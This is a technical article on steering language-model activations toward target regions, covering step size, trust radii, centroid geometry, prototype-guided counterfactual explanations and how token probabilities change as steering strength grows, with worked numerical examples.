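# Steering Neural Network Activations Toward Target Regions: Step Size, Trust Radius and Effects on Output

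## What steering toward a target region means

Activation steering techniques change a neural network's behaviour while it runs, without changing its trained weights. A program shifts the network's activations, which are the numbers computed partway through processing an input, and the network continues from the shifted values. Researchers have used these techniques to make language models refuse dangerous requests, write less toxic text or change their answer to a factual question.

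Steering a network means shifting its activations, the numbers it computes, by some amount in a chosen direction. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that researchers have proposed many ways to choose the direction but understand the size of the shift much less well. If the shift is too small, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too large, it ruins the output. If a network computes similar activations whenever it shows some wanted behaviour, those activations mark out a target region, and the problem becomes how far to move toward that region before the output suffers.

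### Activations, the residual stream and centroids

A neural network is made of layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation with 4,096 numbers, for example, gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so we can measure the distance between two activations or move one toward another.

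Most language models are transformers, which are usually steered at the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site about the inner mechanisms of neural networks, describe layers as reading from this stream and writing back to it. Roughly, a layer turns the vector h into h + F(LN(h)), where LN rescales h to a standard size and F is the layer's computation. Because the layer adds to h without changing it, a shift made at layer 15 stays in the sum that all later layers read.

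*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) gives a concrete example of a target region. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers and recorded the residual stream at the last position of each prompt. A centroid, or prototype, is the average of a set of activations. Rana computed the Argentina centroid at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B by averaging that layer's activations over all the training questions that the model answered with "Argentina", correctly or not. These questions concerned people, towns and films. Late in the network, the nearest centroid matched the model's answer on 86% to 94% of test questions, depending on the model, so the centroid summarises its region well for short factual answers.

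A difference-of-means vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋, points from the centroid of examples without a behaviour to the centroid of examples with it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau computed μ₊ from 500 texts that a model wrote under instructions to show a trait such as joy. For μ₋ they used 500 texts showing the opposite trait or, in other runs, 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. If the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the pairwise differences gives the same vector (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Changing the negative examples shifts μ₋, which changes the direction and length of v.

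### Adding, interpolating and replacing

The commonest intervention adds a fixed steering vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. For positive α, the activation moves a distance of α times the length of v, wherever it starts. This distance is the step length. Because it depends on the length of v, strengths are hard to compare between papers. For example, α = 2 moves the activation 20 units if v has length 10, but only 2 units if v has length 1. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales every vector to length 1, so that α alone sets the step length.

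Steps of the same length have different effects at different layers, so a step's length doesn't fully describe it. For questions that a model answered wrongly, Rana added the right answer's centroid minus the given answer's centroid to the activation, which is a difference-of-means move with α = 1. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also rescaled the moves to fixed fractions of the activation's length. At layer 10, where answers first become easy to read from the activations, a move of 17% of that length corrected 36% of the wrong answers. At layers 3, 6 and 8, a move of 44% corrected at most 4%, no better than a random move of the same size.

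Interpolation moves an activation a fraction of the way to a centroid p:

h′ = h + η(p − h)

With η = 0 the activation doesn't move, and with η = 1 it lands on p. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use this form in *From Directions to Regions*, written as (1 − α)x + αμ, because a centroid is an absolute location in activation space, whereas a steering vector is an offset with no location. The step length depends on how far the activation starts from p. If one activation is 10 units from p and another is 2 units away, adding a vector of length 4 moves both by 4 units, and if the vector points at p, it carries the nearer activation past the target. Interpolating with η = 0.5 moves them by 5 units and 1 unit, and neither can overshoot.

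Replacement substitutes a new activation for the original. The simplest version uses p itself, which is interpolation with η = 1 and erases the differences between activations at that position. *SAKE* (2025), a method for editing the facts a language model outputs, instead replaces h with m(h) = Ah + b, where A and b are chosen so that the cloud of source activations takes on the mean and spread of the target cloud. Different activations then land at different points in the target region. If the two clouds have the same shape, A leaves h unchanged and b is the difference of means, so the replacement is equivalent to adding v with α = 1.

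These interventions overlap in practice. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) takes any steering rule T and replaces the activation h with (1 − g)h + gT(h). A small classifier computes g, a number between 0 and 1, for each token based on how strongly its activation resembles those of unwanted text. When T adds a vector, g scales the strength, and when T jumps to a centroid, g serves as η.

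### Capping the move

None of these formulas bounds the distance an activation travels. Interpolation cannot go past the centroid, but the centroid may be very far away. A trust radius r supplies the missing bound:

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ r

The bars denote straight-line length. If a proposed move is longer than r, the simplest fix is to shorten it to length r without changing its direction, which programmers call clipping.

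Suppose an activation has two coordinates and sits at h = (0, 0), and the target centroid is at p = (6, 8), a distance of 10 away. Interpolating with η = 0.5 would move the activation by (3, 4), a distance of 5. This exceeds a trust radius of 3, so clipping multiplies the move by 3/5, giving (1.8, 2.4). The activation is then a distance of 7 from the centroid, having covered 30% of the way rather than the 50% set by η.

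With these settings, the cap limits the step for any activation more than 6 units from the centroid. An activation 40 units away moves by 3, like the one 10 units away, while an activation 4 units away still moves by 2. Changing η from 0.5 to 0.6 would not change the steps of the distant activations. An experimenter who tunes η without checking how often the cap binds may be tuning it to no effect.

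If a method moves an activation in several steps, we must also decide whether the radius limits each step or the total displacement. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, updates an activation repeatedly and computes a new direction from each new position. In the example above, two steps move the activation 6 units from its starting point if the radius limits each step, but the activation stops at 3 units if the radius limits the total. Here, "trust radius" means the limit on total displacement from the starting point.

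### The trust region in numerical optimisation

The name "trust radius" comes from numerical optimisation, where the radius has a more active role. An optimiser looks for the inputs that minimise a function f. Evaluating f everywhere would take too much computation, so the optimiser builds a simple approximation, usually a quadratic, that is close to f near the current point and less accurate further away. The trust region is the ball around the current point within which the optimiser relies on that approximation.

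*Practical Topics in Optimization* (Lu, 2025) describes the standard algorithm. In each round, the optimiser finds the step that minimises the approximation without leaving the ball. It then evaluates f at the proposed point and divides the actual reduction in f by the reduction the approximation predicted. If this ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the ball, the optimiser doubles the radius, up to a fixed maximum. If the ratio is below 0.25, it cuts the radius to a third. The optimiser takes the step only if the ratio exceeds a small acceptance threshold. Otherwise it stays at the current point and tries again with the smaller ball.

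If the approximation predicts that f will fall by 10 and f falls by 9, the ratio is 0.9, and the next ball is twice as wide, provided the step reached the edge. If f falls by only 2, the ratio is 0.2. With an acceptance threshold of 0.1, the optimiser keeps the step but shrinks the ball. If f rises, the ratio is negative and the optimiser rejects the step. Lu attributes the cut-offs to practical experience. Elmarassy, Schmitt and Smith (2026), in *Accelerating fits in high-energy physics and beyond*, instead suggest shrinking below 0.5 and growing above 0.9. They too enlarge the region only after a step that reached its boundary, which makes sense because a step that stops inside the region gives no evidence about what happens further out.

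In activation steering, "trust region" can also mean a cap with no such feedback. The method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) sets the radius to the distance from the activation to the nearest centroid. The paper calls the resulting sphere a trust region, but the method does not adjust the radius based on the model's output. A steering method with real feedback would have to predict an effect, such as how much a 3-unit move should raise the log-probability of the wanted answer, then run the remaining layers and resize the radius according to how accurate the prediction was. Without that check, the radius is a guess, possibly a good one, about where the network still behaves normally.

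### Why a centroid can be an untypical activation

That guess usually rests on the idea of an activation manifold, the curved, lower-dimensional set near which a model's unmodified activations lie. A network does not produce every possible list of 4,096 numbers. Shafran and colleagues build their method on earlier findings that activations gather in clusters and vary mainly along a few directions within each cluster. An activation far from the manifold is called off-manifold, and the later layers never had to handle such inputs in training. This is the usual explanation for steered models that produce broken text, but the evidence for it is mixed.

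The centroid of the target examples, which is their average, can easily lie off the manifold. For example, the average of points spread evenly around a circle is at its centre, where there are no points. Similarly, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) warns that a straight move half-way from one centroid to another on a curved manifold may leave the curve.

High dimension produces the same effect without curvature. An example is a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with 4,096 dimensions (the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The squared distance of a sample from the mean is the sum of 4,096 squared deviations that average 1 each, so it is about 4,096, and the distance is about 64. The standard deviation of that distance is only roughly 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 61 and 67 units from the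 mean, in a thin shell around an empty middle.

Interventions with similar formulas can therefore move an activation to different places relative to the target cloud. Suppose the source and target clouds both have this shape, and a typical source activation is μ₋ + z, where z has length 64. Adding the difference of means gives μ₊ + z, which is 64 units from the target centroid, as the target's own samples typically are. Interpolating with η = 1 gives μ₊, the centroid itself, which resembles no sample. An activation already inside the target cloud would be better left alone, because moving it halfway to the centroid reduces its distance from the typical 64 units to 32.

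Real activations are less extreme because their spread varies greatly between directions. Rana had to rescale the residual stream before measuring distances, since a few dimensions with very large values would otherwise have dominated every comparison. If a cloud has unit spread in only ten directions, its samples lie about 3 units from the mean, but that distance varies considerably from sample to sample, and a point at the centre is far less unusual. How hollow a particular target region is has to be measured.

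Averaging also tends to shorten vectors, because the parts that differ between examples cancel. If the centroid in the Gaussian example has length 64, and the offsets are at right angles to it, a typical activation has a length of about 90. It is less clear whether this difference in length matters. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, across seven language models and four sets of concepts, simple classifiers recognised a concept almost as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation, but performed close to chance from its length alone. Length can still affect later computation even when it carries no meaning, because a layer output of the usual size turns a shorter vector further when added to it.

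### What experiments measure

An obvious way to measure the effect of steering is to check whether the wanted behaviour appears. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used another language model to judge whether each one showed the trait. This kind of sampling can miss small changes in probability. If steering raises the probability of a joyful word from one in ten million to one in a million, 384 completions will almost certainly look the same as before, and an experimenter may conclude that short steps do nothing. When steering is strong, a judge that scores only joy can give the top score to a text that repeats the word "joy" forty times.

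Many studies therefore add a second score, for coherence or fluency. Shafran and colleagues had a language model rate each completion from 0 to 2 for the target concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, then combined the two with a harmonic mean, which gives zero if either score is zero. Fluent text can still be false or irrelevant. They also tried 15 strengths for each centroid and reported the best. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it doesn't show how narrow the range of good strengths was, which is what someone choosing a step size most needs to know.

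Perplexity is easier to measure because it needs no judge. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. High values often accompany garbled text, but a sound passage on an unusual subject can also score high. Repetition, one of the most common failures of heavy steering, can score low because a repeated phrase becomes very predictable. A related test measures how much steering worsens the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with a million tokens from the web, using cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. This test detects general damage to prediction, but it is a weak measure of the replies the steered model would write itself.

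KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities before and after steering and is zero when they are identical. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) chooses from a list the largest steering strength that keeps the divergence under a threshold. The divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, but not whether the change was wanted. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, raising either to 0.9 produces a divergence of about 0.51. The divergence is also measured one token at a time, and small shifts can add up over a long reply.

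Utility means performance on tasks that steering should not affect, such as accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A model can choose the right option and still be unable to write a coherent page, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that steering has not damaged the model's long answers.

Any measure of success needs a comparison with random moves of the same length. In Rana's experiments, moving a wrongly answered question toward the right centroid 90% of the way through the network produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Random moves of equal length produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases, but they changed the reply in 14% to 34%. If Rana had measured only whether the reply changed, a fair part of the apparent success would have come from disturbance alone.

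## Moving an input toward a class prototype

In Rana's control runs, random moves often changed a model's reply without producing the right answer. Researchers who explain classifiers' decisions had met a similar problem with inputs. A counterfactual is a small change to an input that changes the classifier's answer, such as the rise in income that would get a rejected loan application approved. The smallest such change may produce an input that looks nothing like the new class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, addressed this by pulling the altered input toward a prototype of the new class. Steering toward a prototype comes from this method, which moves the input rather than an activation.

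One example is a house that a model values below £500,000. Raising the number of bedrooms in the model's input until the valuation passes £500,000 may produce something that still resembles houses in general. But it doesn't resemble houses worth more than £500,000, because its floor area is still that of a cheaper house.

### The terms of the loss

Write x₀ for the original input and δ for the change. The method searches for the δ that minimises

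L = c·L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + L_AE + L_proto

The prediction term L_pred is the probability of the original class minus the probability of the most probable other class. A constant κ limits how far below zero the term can go. Van Looveren and Klaise set κ to 0, so moving the input further does not lower the term once another class is more probable than the original.

Two terms penalise the change δ. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, and it pushes small changes to exactly zero, which makes δ sparse. ‖δ‖₂² is the squared length of δ, so it penalises large changes most heavily.

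The term L_AE = γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂² measures how poorly an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, reconstructs the modified input x₀ + δ. An autoencoder reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data, so the term penalises such inputs. It does not measure which class the input resembles. In one run without a prototype, the search turned a handwritten 5 into an image that the classifier labelled 3 but that still looked like a 5.

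The loss term L_proto = θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − p‖₂² supplies the missing information about class. ENC is the compressing half of the autoencoder, and p is the prototype. To compute p, the method first uses the classifier to label a sample of the training data. For each class other than the original one, it encodes the examples and averages the K encodings nearest to ENC(x₀). The average nearest to ENC(x₀) becomes p. The prototype therefore depends on the input, unlike Rana's centroids, which were the same for every question with a given answer. Without an encoder, the method works in the original feature space and uses a single training example as the prototype, the k-th nearest from another class.

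A larger K changes the target and also lengthens the move, because averaging over more examples puts the prototype p further from the input. Van Looveren and Klaise tried K = 2, 5, 20 and the whole class on handwritten digits. The results improved at first, as the prototype took in examples further from the boundary with the original class, but got worse with the whole class, which includes examples close to other, unrelated classes.

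### What the prototype changed

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Van Looveren and Klaise drew 50 test images of each digit and tested six versions of the loss. For each version, they ran three searches per image, giving 1,500 counterfactuals. All six versions kept the two penalties on δ. K was 5, and θ was 200, or 100 when the autoencoder term was present.

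They scored the realism of each altered image with a ratio called IM1. Two autoencoders reconstruct the image, one trained only on the new class and the other only on the original class. IM1 is the first autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the second's. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means the image fits the new class better than the original one.

| Terms besides the penalties on δ | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 |
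|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

Adding the prototype to the prediction term cut the search time by 77% and IM1 by 26%. The prediction term could then be dropped, since the prototype alone gave the best IM1. Dropping it matters most when the experimenter can query a classifier but not inspect its internals. Estimating the gradient of the prediction term for one 28 × 28 image takes 1,568 queries, and 100 search steps took 54.64 seconds with that term and 0.53 seconds with the prototype instead. However, using the prototype changed the image more.

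A second experiment, on 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, used single training examples as prototypes. Adding a prototype to the search reduced its average time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared many counterfactual methods on common datasets. The prototype method was among those that changed the fewest features, but it was the slowest of the methods for single inputs, at 474 seconds on average.

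The gains in realism should be read with more caution. Even the best average IM1 on the digits, 1.10, is above 1, which suggests that many altered images still fitted their original class at least as well as the new one. IM1 is also a doubtful measure of realism. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows counterfactuals from the prototype method that look less realistic than another method's but have much lower (better) IM1 scores, and *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that IM1 scores differed little between three methods on more complex datasets. Van Looveren and Klaise also reported gains on a second score, IM2, but *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) omits IM2 because it failed a sanity check.

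*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) compared the distributions directly and found that counterfactuals from the prototype method stayed within the distribution of the original class. The changes often resembled adversarial perturbations, small changes that make a classifier err without making the input look different. So the prototype method could stop well short of typical members of the new class, even though it explicitly pulls inputs toward them.

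### The weights as a soft trust radius

The loss has no hard limit on the length of δ. Its weights do a similar job, because the penalties on δ pull the input back to where it started while θ pulls it toward the prototype. A simplified case shows how they trade off. If we work in the original feature space and keep only ‖δ‖₂² and the prototype term, the best change is

δ = θ/(1 + θ) · (p − x₀)

This is interpolation toward the prototype with η = θ/(1 + θ). With θ = 1 the input moves halfway, and with θ = 100 it moves 99% of the way. Restoring the sparsity term shortens the move slightly and leaves unchanged any features that already nearly match the prototype.

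The weights therefore fix a fraction of the distance to the prototype rather than an absolute distance. A hard radius could give the same result as the weights for any single input, but the radius would be different for each input. With a real encoder, the fraction also depends on how strongly ENC stretches or shrinks distances, so a value of θ that works for one encoder is a poor guide to what will work for another.

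Even weights as high as 100 or 200 don't necessarily move the input nearly all the way to the prototype, because the method returns the smallest change that altered the classifier's prediction, rather than the point with the lowest loss. It chooses among the points the search visited and measures the size of each change by the two penalties on δ. A search that starts at x₀ and moves toward p crosses the class boundary early, and the method tends to return a point from soon after the crossing. The prototype therefore mostly determines where the input crosses the boundary, and has less influence on how far it goes afterwards. This would explain both the improvement in IM1 and the counterfactuals that stayed near their original class.

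*CFProto*, Seldon's documentation for the method's software, describes two further controls. The software lowers c after a successful search, which gives the other terms more weight, and raises it after a failure. It can also reject a counterfactual if its distance from the original class's prototype, divided by its distance from the new one, is below a threshold. A threshold of 2 would require the result to be at least twice as far from the old prototype as from the new one. This sets a minimum amount of progress, which the size penalties cannot do, but the default threshold of 0 accepts every counterfactual.

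### Radii that adapt during the search

In *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) used a hard radius and adjusted it with the feedback rule of classical trust-region optimisation, applied to a local approximation of the classifier's response. They wanted to find small adversarial perturbations, so the method does not draw the input toward typical members of another class. The adaptive radius needed no tuning and produced perturbations of about the same average size as a hand-tuned fixed radius. The radius limits each step but not the total displacement, because the search continues until the label changes.

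Other searches adapt the radius without a local approximation. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) uses one of these, *Growing Spheres*, as a component. Growing Spheres samples candidates from a large sphere and halves the radius until it finds no acceptable ones. It then searches outward in shells until it finds one again. This locates a nearby acceptable point, but it also does nothing to move that point deeper into the new class.

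*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) uses the dataset to set the step size and trust radius before the search begins. The step size is proportional to a median radius of support from the target class, and the trust radius to the median distance to the decision boundary. In one attempt to turn an 8 into a 3, the standard search failed to change the label and ended 11.32 units from the nearest training example of a 3. The adjusted search changed the label and ended 6.06 units away. One image is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difference between the distance to the boundary and the distance to the examples beyond it, which a single radius conflates.

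### From the boundary into the target cluster

Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering*, made that separation explicit. They worked with clusters instead of a classifier's classes. K-means, the simpler of their two cases, assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centroid. To move a point from a source cluster with centroid m_s to a target cluster with centroid m_t, they look for the nearest z that satisfies

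‖z − m_s‖² = ‖z − m_t‖² + ε‖m_t − m_s‖²

The number ε is the plausibility factor. With ε = 0, z is equally far from both centroids and lies on the boundary. Larger values place z deeper in the target cluster. If every feature can change, the solution moves the input along m_t − m_s, the difference of means, by an amount that depends on the starting point.

Suppose the centroids are 10 units apart and the point starts at m_s. It must move 5 units to reach the boundary, 7.5 units for ε = 0.5, and 10 units for ε = 1, which takes it to the target centroid. A point that starts 3 units along the line moves 3 units less in each case. The move doesn't change any offset at right angles to the line, so unlike interpolation it doesn't erase the differences between inputs.

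Vardakas and colleagues illustrated this with 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, moving an image from a cluster of mostly zeros to a cluster of mostly twos. With ε = 0, the altered digit was a blend of a zero and a two. With a larger ε, it was clearly a two. Reaching typical members of the target class therefore takes a longer step than changing the label. In the 10-unit example, a 5-unit step is enough to change the label, but the target's members are centred 10 units along the line. An experimenter who wants a typical example but stops when the label first changes will consistently choose too short a step.

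*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) builds the second requirement into the loss, which penalises a counterfactual that is less probable, under a model of the data, than the median training example. Once the counterfactual reaches that level, the penalty is zero and the loss only favours staying close to the original input. A prototype term, by contrast, keeps pulling the input until it reaches the prototype.

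The same plausibility factor, ε, moves a point different distances depending on the type of cluster. For Gaussian clusters, Vardakas and colleagues require the target cluster's density at z, weighted by the cluster's share of the data, to be 1 + ε times the source's. If two equally common clusters have unit spread and centroids 10 units apart, ε = 1 moves the point only about 0.07 units past the boundary, because the density ratio changes quickly there. In k-means, the same ε moves it 5 units past. Experimenters should therefore convert ε into a step length before comparing settings.

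Vardakas and colleagues also compared their method with the prototype method on five small datasets. Their method found closer counterfactuals in under a thousandth of a second, while the prototype method took between about 55 and 736 seconds. They set ε almost to zero, so their formula directly computed the nearest boundary point. The result confirms that the formula finds short moves, but the test didn't measure how typical the endpoints were.

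### How far the same direction remains valid

With three or more clusters, a point midway between the source and target centroids may be closer to a third, so crossing the boundary between the first two does not always put a point in the target cluster. In *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) tested the two-centroid formula with ε = 0 on 26.3 million pairs of a starting point and a target cluster, and it missed the target cluster in 19.42% of them. One diabetes dataset supplied most of the pairs, but the average failure rate across the ten datasets was still about 17%, even though three of them had only two clusters and so could not produce this error.

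Their own method, VoICE, uses the whole region in which the target centroid is the nearest one. It cuts off any part outside the observed range of each feature, then shrinks the region toward its centroid as far as it can without losing any of the cluster's members. The counterfactual z* is the closest point in what remains. (Centroids suit compact clusters. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) handles irregular ones by requiring the counterfactual to lie within a set distance of a core point, a point in a dense part of the target cluster.)

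VoICE then measures how much further the input could go in the same direction. It follows the line

z(λ) = x₀ + λ(z* − x₀)

from λ = 1, where the input first enters the region, to λ = ρ, where it leaves. The directional tolerance is τ = ρ − 1. If the shortest valid step is 2 units and τ is 1.5, any step from 2 to 5 units along that line ends in the target region.

Across five datasets with 4 to 30 features, the average τ ranged from 1.27 for wholesale customers' spending to 2.81 for breast tumour measurements. On average, an input could therefore travel between 2.27 and 3.81 times the shortest valid step before leaving the region. However, an input whose line crosses only a corner of the region may have almost no room beyond that step.

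The tumour data had the highest tolerance and needed the least movement to reach the region, while the customer data had the lowest tolerance and needed the most. Part of this may come from measuring τ in multiples of the shortest step that reaches the region. With a shortest step of 0.5 units and τ = 2.8, the input can move 1.4 units further before leaving the region. With a shortest step of 4 units and τ = 1.3, it can move 5.2 units further. To set a trust radius in this direction, we need the step length at which the input leaves the region, which is ρ times the shortest step.

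## How next-token probabilities change as steering strength grows

Steering a language model shifts the probabilities of all the tokens in its vocabulary at once. A classifier's answer, by contrast, flips at a boundary, so an experimenter can compute the step that reaches it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived formulas for how token probabilities change as the steering strength α grows. These are exact only for a much simplified model, but most of the patterns also appeared in the eleven real language models they tested.

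### The simplified model

The simplified model divides its vocabulary into concepts, which are non-overlapping groups with the same number of tokens. One concept might contain lower-case letters, another upper-case letters and another Greek letters. Each context (the text before the next token) uses tokens from a single concept, but the next token may come from a different one. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z and all other contexts with a lower probability b_z. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

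The network consists only of a stored activation h for each context and a matrix W that turns h into logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. It has no attention and no further layers after the steered one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. This is achievable for such a small problem. In one run, the loss fell to about 1.3318, and the lowest possible value was about 1.3317. The other assumptions are less realistic, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. Real contexts mix concepts, and no fixed list of tokens captures an abstract concept such as lying.

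The steering vector v is a difference of means over q contexts that belong to the target concept (the set P) and q that don't (the set N). Because W is linear, adding αv to an activation raises each token's logit by α times the difference between its average logits in the two sets. In a perfectly trained model, a logit is the logarithm of the training probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, which the softmax ignores. The logit of z therefore changes by αM(z), where

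M(z) = (1/q) · [Σ_P log p(z | c) − Σ_N log p(z | c)]

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of token z. If M(z) = 2, the token's geometric mean probability is e², or about 7.4, times as high after the target contexts as after the others. In the simplified model, M is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. M depends on the contexts used to build v, but not on the prompt we are steering.

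Turning the new logits back into probabilities gives

p(z | α) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose we steer toward joy, and the prompt "After the exam, she felt" has only three possible continuations. At α = 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which gives 0.37, 0.68 and 0.26. These add up to 1.31, so we divide each by 1.31.

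| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "tired" (M = −1) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 1.80 |

"Happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it belongs to the target concept and we never changed direction. The reason is in the derivative of the formula:

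dp(z | α)/dα = p(z | α)·(M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by its current probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once its M is below it. Steering moves probability toward tokens with high M, so the average rises as α grows. It passes 1, the M of "happy", at about α = 1.11, where the probability of "happy" peaks at 0.52. "Ecstatic" has the highest M in the vocabulary, which the average can never pass, so its probability always rises. "Tired" has the lowest M, so its probability always falls. Every token between these extremes has exactly one peak, but if that peak is at a negative α, the token's probability only falls as α grows from zero.

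Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at lower steering strengths than tokens inside it, because their M is lower. A rare fourth word with M = 0 would gain a little probability until about α = 0.3, where the average M rises above zero, and then fade. A slight rise in the probability of unrelated words at low strengths therefore does not mean that the steering vector points the wrong way.

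The position of a peak also depends on the prompt. If the three words start with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 because the prompt is already cheerful, "happy" peaks at about α = 0.23 instead of 1.11. A strength tuned on gloomy prompts would overshoot this peak, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting α to each prompt.

### The target concept rises along a sigmoid

The two joyful words together have a probability of 0.30 at α = 0, then 0.80, 0.98 and 0.999 at the next three strengths. If F is the total probability of a concept, its log-odds change at the rate

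d/dα log(F/(1 − F)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

For the target concept this difference is always positive, so F rises throughout. If the difference were constant, F would follow an exact sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that is steepest where F is 0.5 and flattens near 0 and 1. In the example, the log-odds of the joyful words rise by 2.25, 2.47 and 2.71 over successive units of α, so the curve is a slightly distorted sigmoid.

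*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) reported that the measured effect on a concept grows roughly as tanh(α), which is a sigmoid with a different scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derived the same shape by treating steering as a change in how strongly the model expects a concept before it reads any evidence, which makes the log-odds linear in the strength. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, while steering it toward personas such as a psychopath and putting up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Examples and steering both added to the log-odds, so a prompt with more examples needed less steering. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, but only at strengths between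 −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others.

Concepts other than the target can behave differently. A concept whose tokens all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary declines steadily as α grows. A concept that contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens vanishes at both extremes, since all the probability goes to the highest-M tokens for large positive α and to the lowest-M tokens for large negative α. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe such concepts in their commentary as returning to their unsteered probability, but their limit formula and its proof give zero.)

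The total probability of concept words can be high even when most of it falls on a few words. Between α = 1 and α = 3, the total probability of joyful words rises from 0.80 to 0.999, while the share of "ecstatic" among them rises from 35% to 80%. The later part of this increase in α adds little to the probability of joyful words but makes repetition much more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a favourable range of strengths, in which target tokens are likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them.

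### The cost near zero

To measure damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used the increase in cross-entropy on the training data. For one context, the formula above makes this increase

ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z)·exp(αM(z)) − α·Σ p(z)M(z)

For small α, the terms proportional to α cancel and leave

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½·Var(M)·α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model expects. For many contexts, we average the variances, weighting each context by its frequency. Doubling a small step therefore quadruples its cost. In the three-word example the variance is 1.03, so α = 0.1 costs about 0.005 and α = 0.2 about 0.02. A vector that gives all likely tokens nearly the same M costs little, but it also changes little.

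The quadratic approximation holds only for α near zero. For large α, the simplified model's cross-entropy grows in proportion to α without limit, because the probability of every token except those with the highest M shrinks exponentially. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises its activations.

### Why the prompt stops mattering at very large strengths

RMSNorm, a form of normalisation, divides an activation by its length, then multiplies it by √d (where d is the number of coordinates) and multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed factor. Transformers do this at the input of every attention and feed-forward layer, and once more before computing the logits.

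If we add αv to the residual stream at some layer, the stream at the end of the network is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered activation at that layer and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Because those layers read only normalised inputs, the size of R(α) has a ceiling that does not depend on α. The term αv has no ceiling and eventually dwarfs the others. The final normalisation then divides by a length that is almost entirely due to v, and the logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ, where LN is the normalisation. Neither h nor the prompt appears in this limit.

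For example, suppose h has length 50 and is perpendicular to v, which has length 1. If we ignore R(α), the angle between the steered activation and v is 45 degrees at α = 50, under 6 degrees at α = 500, and about half a degree at α = 5,000. The normalisation keeps only the direction, so increasing α further hardly changes its output.

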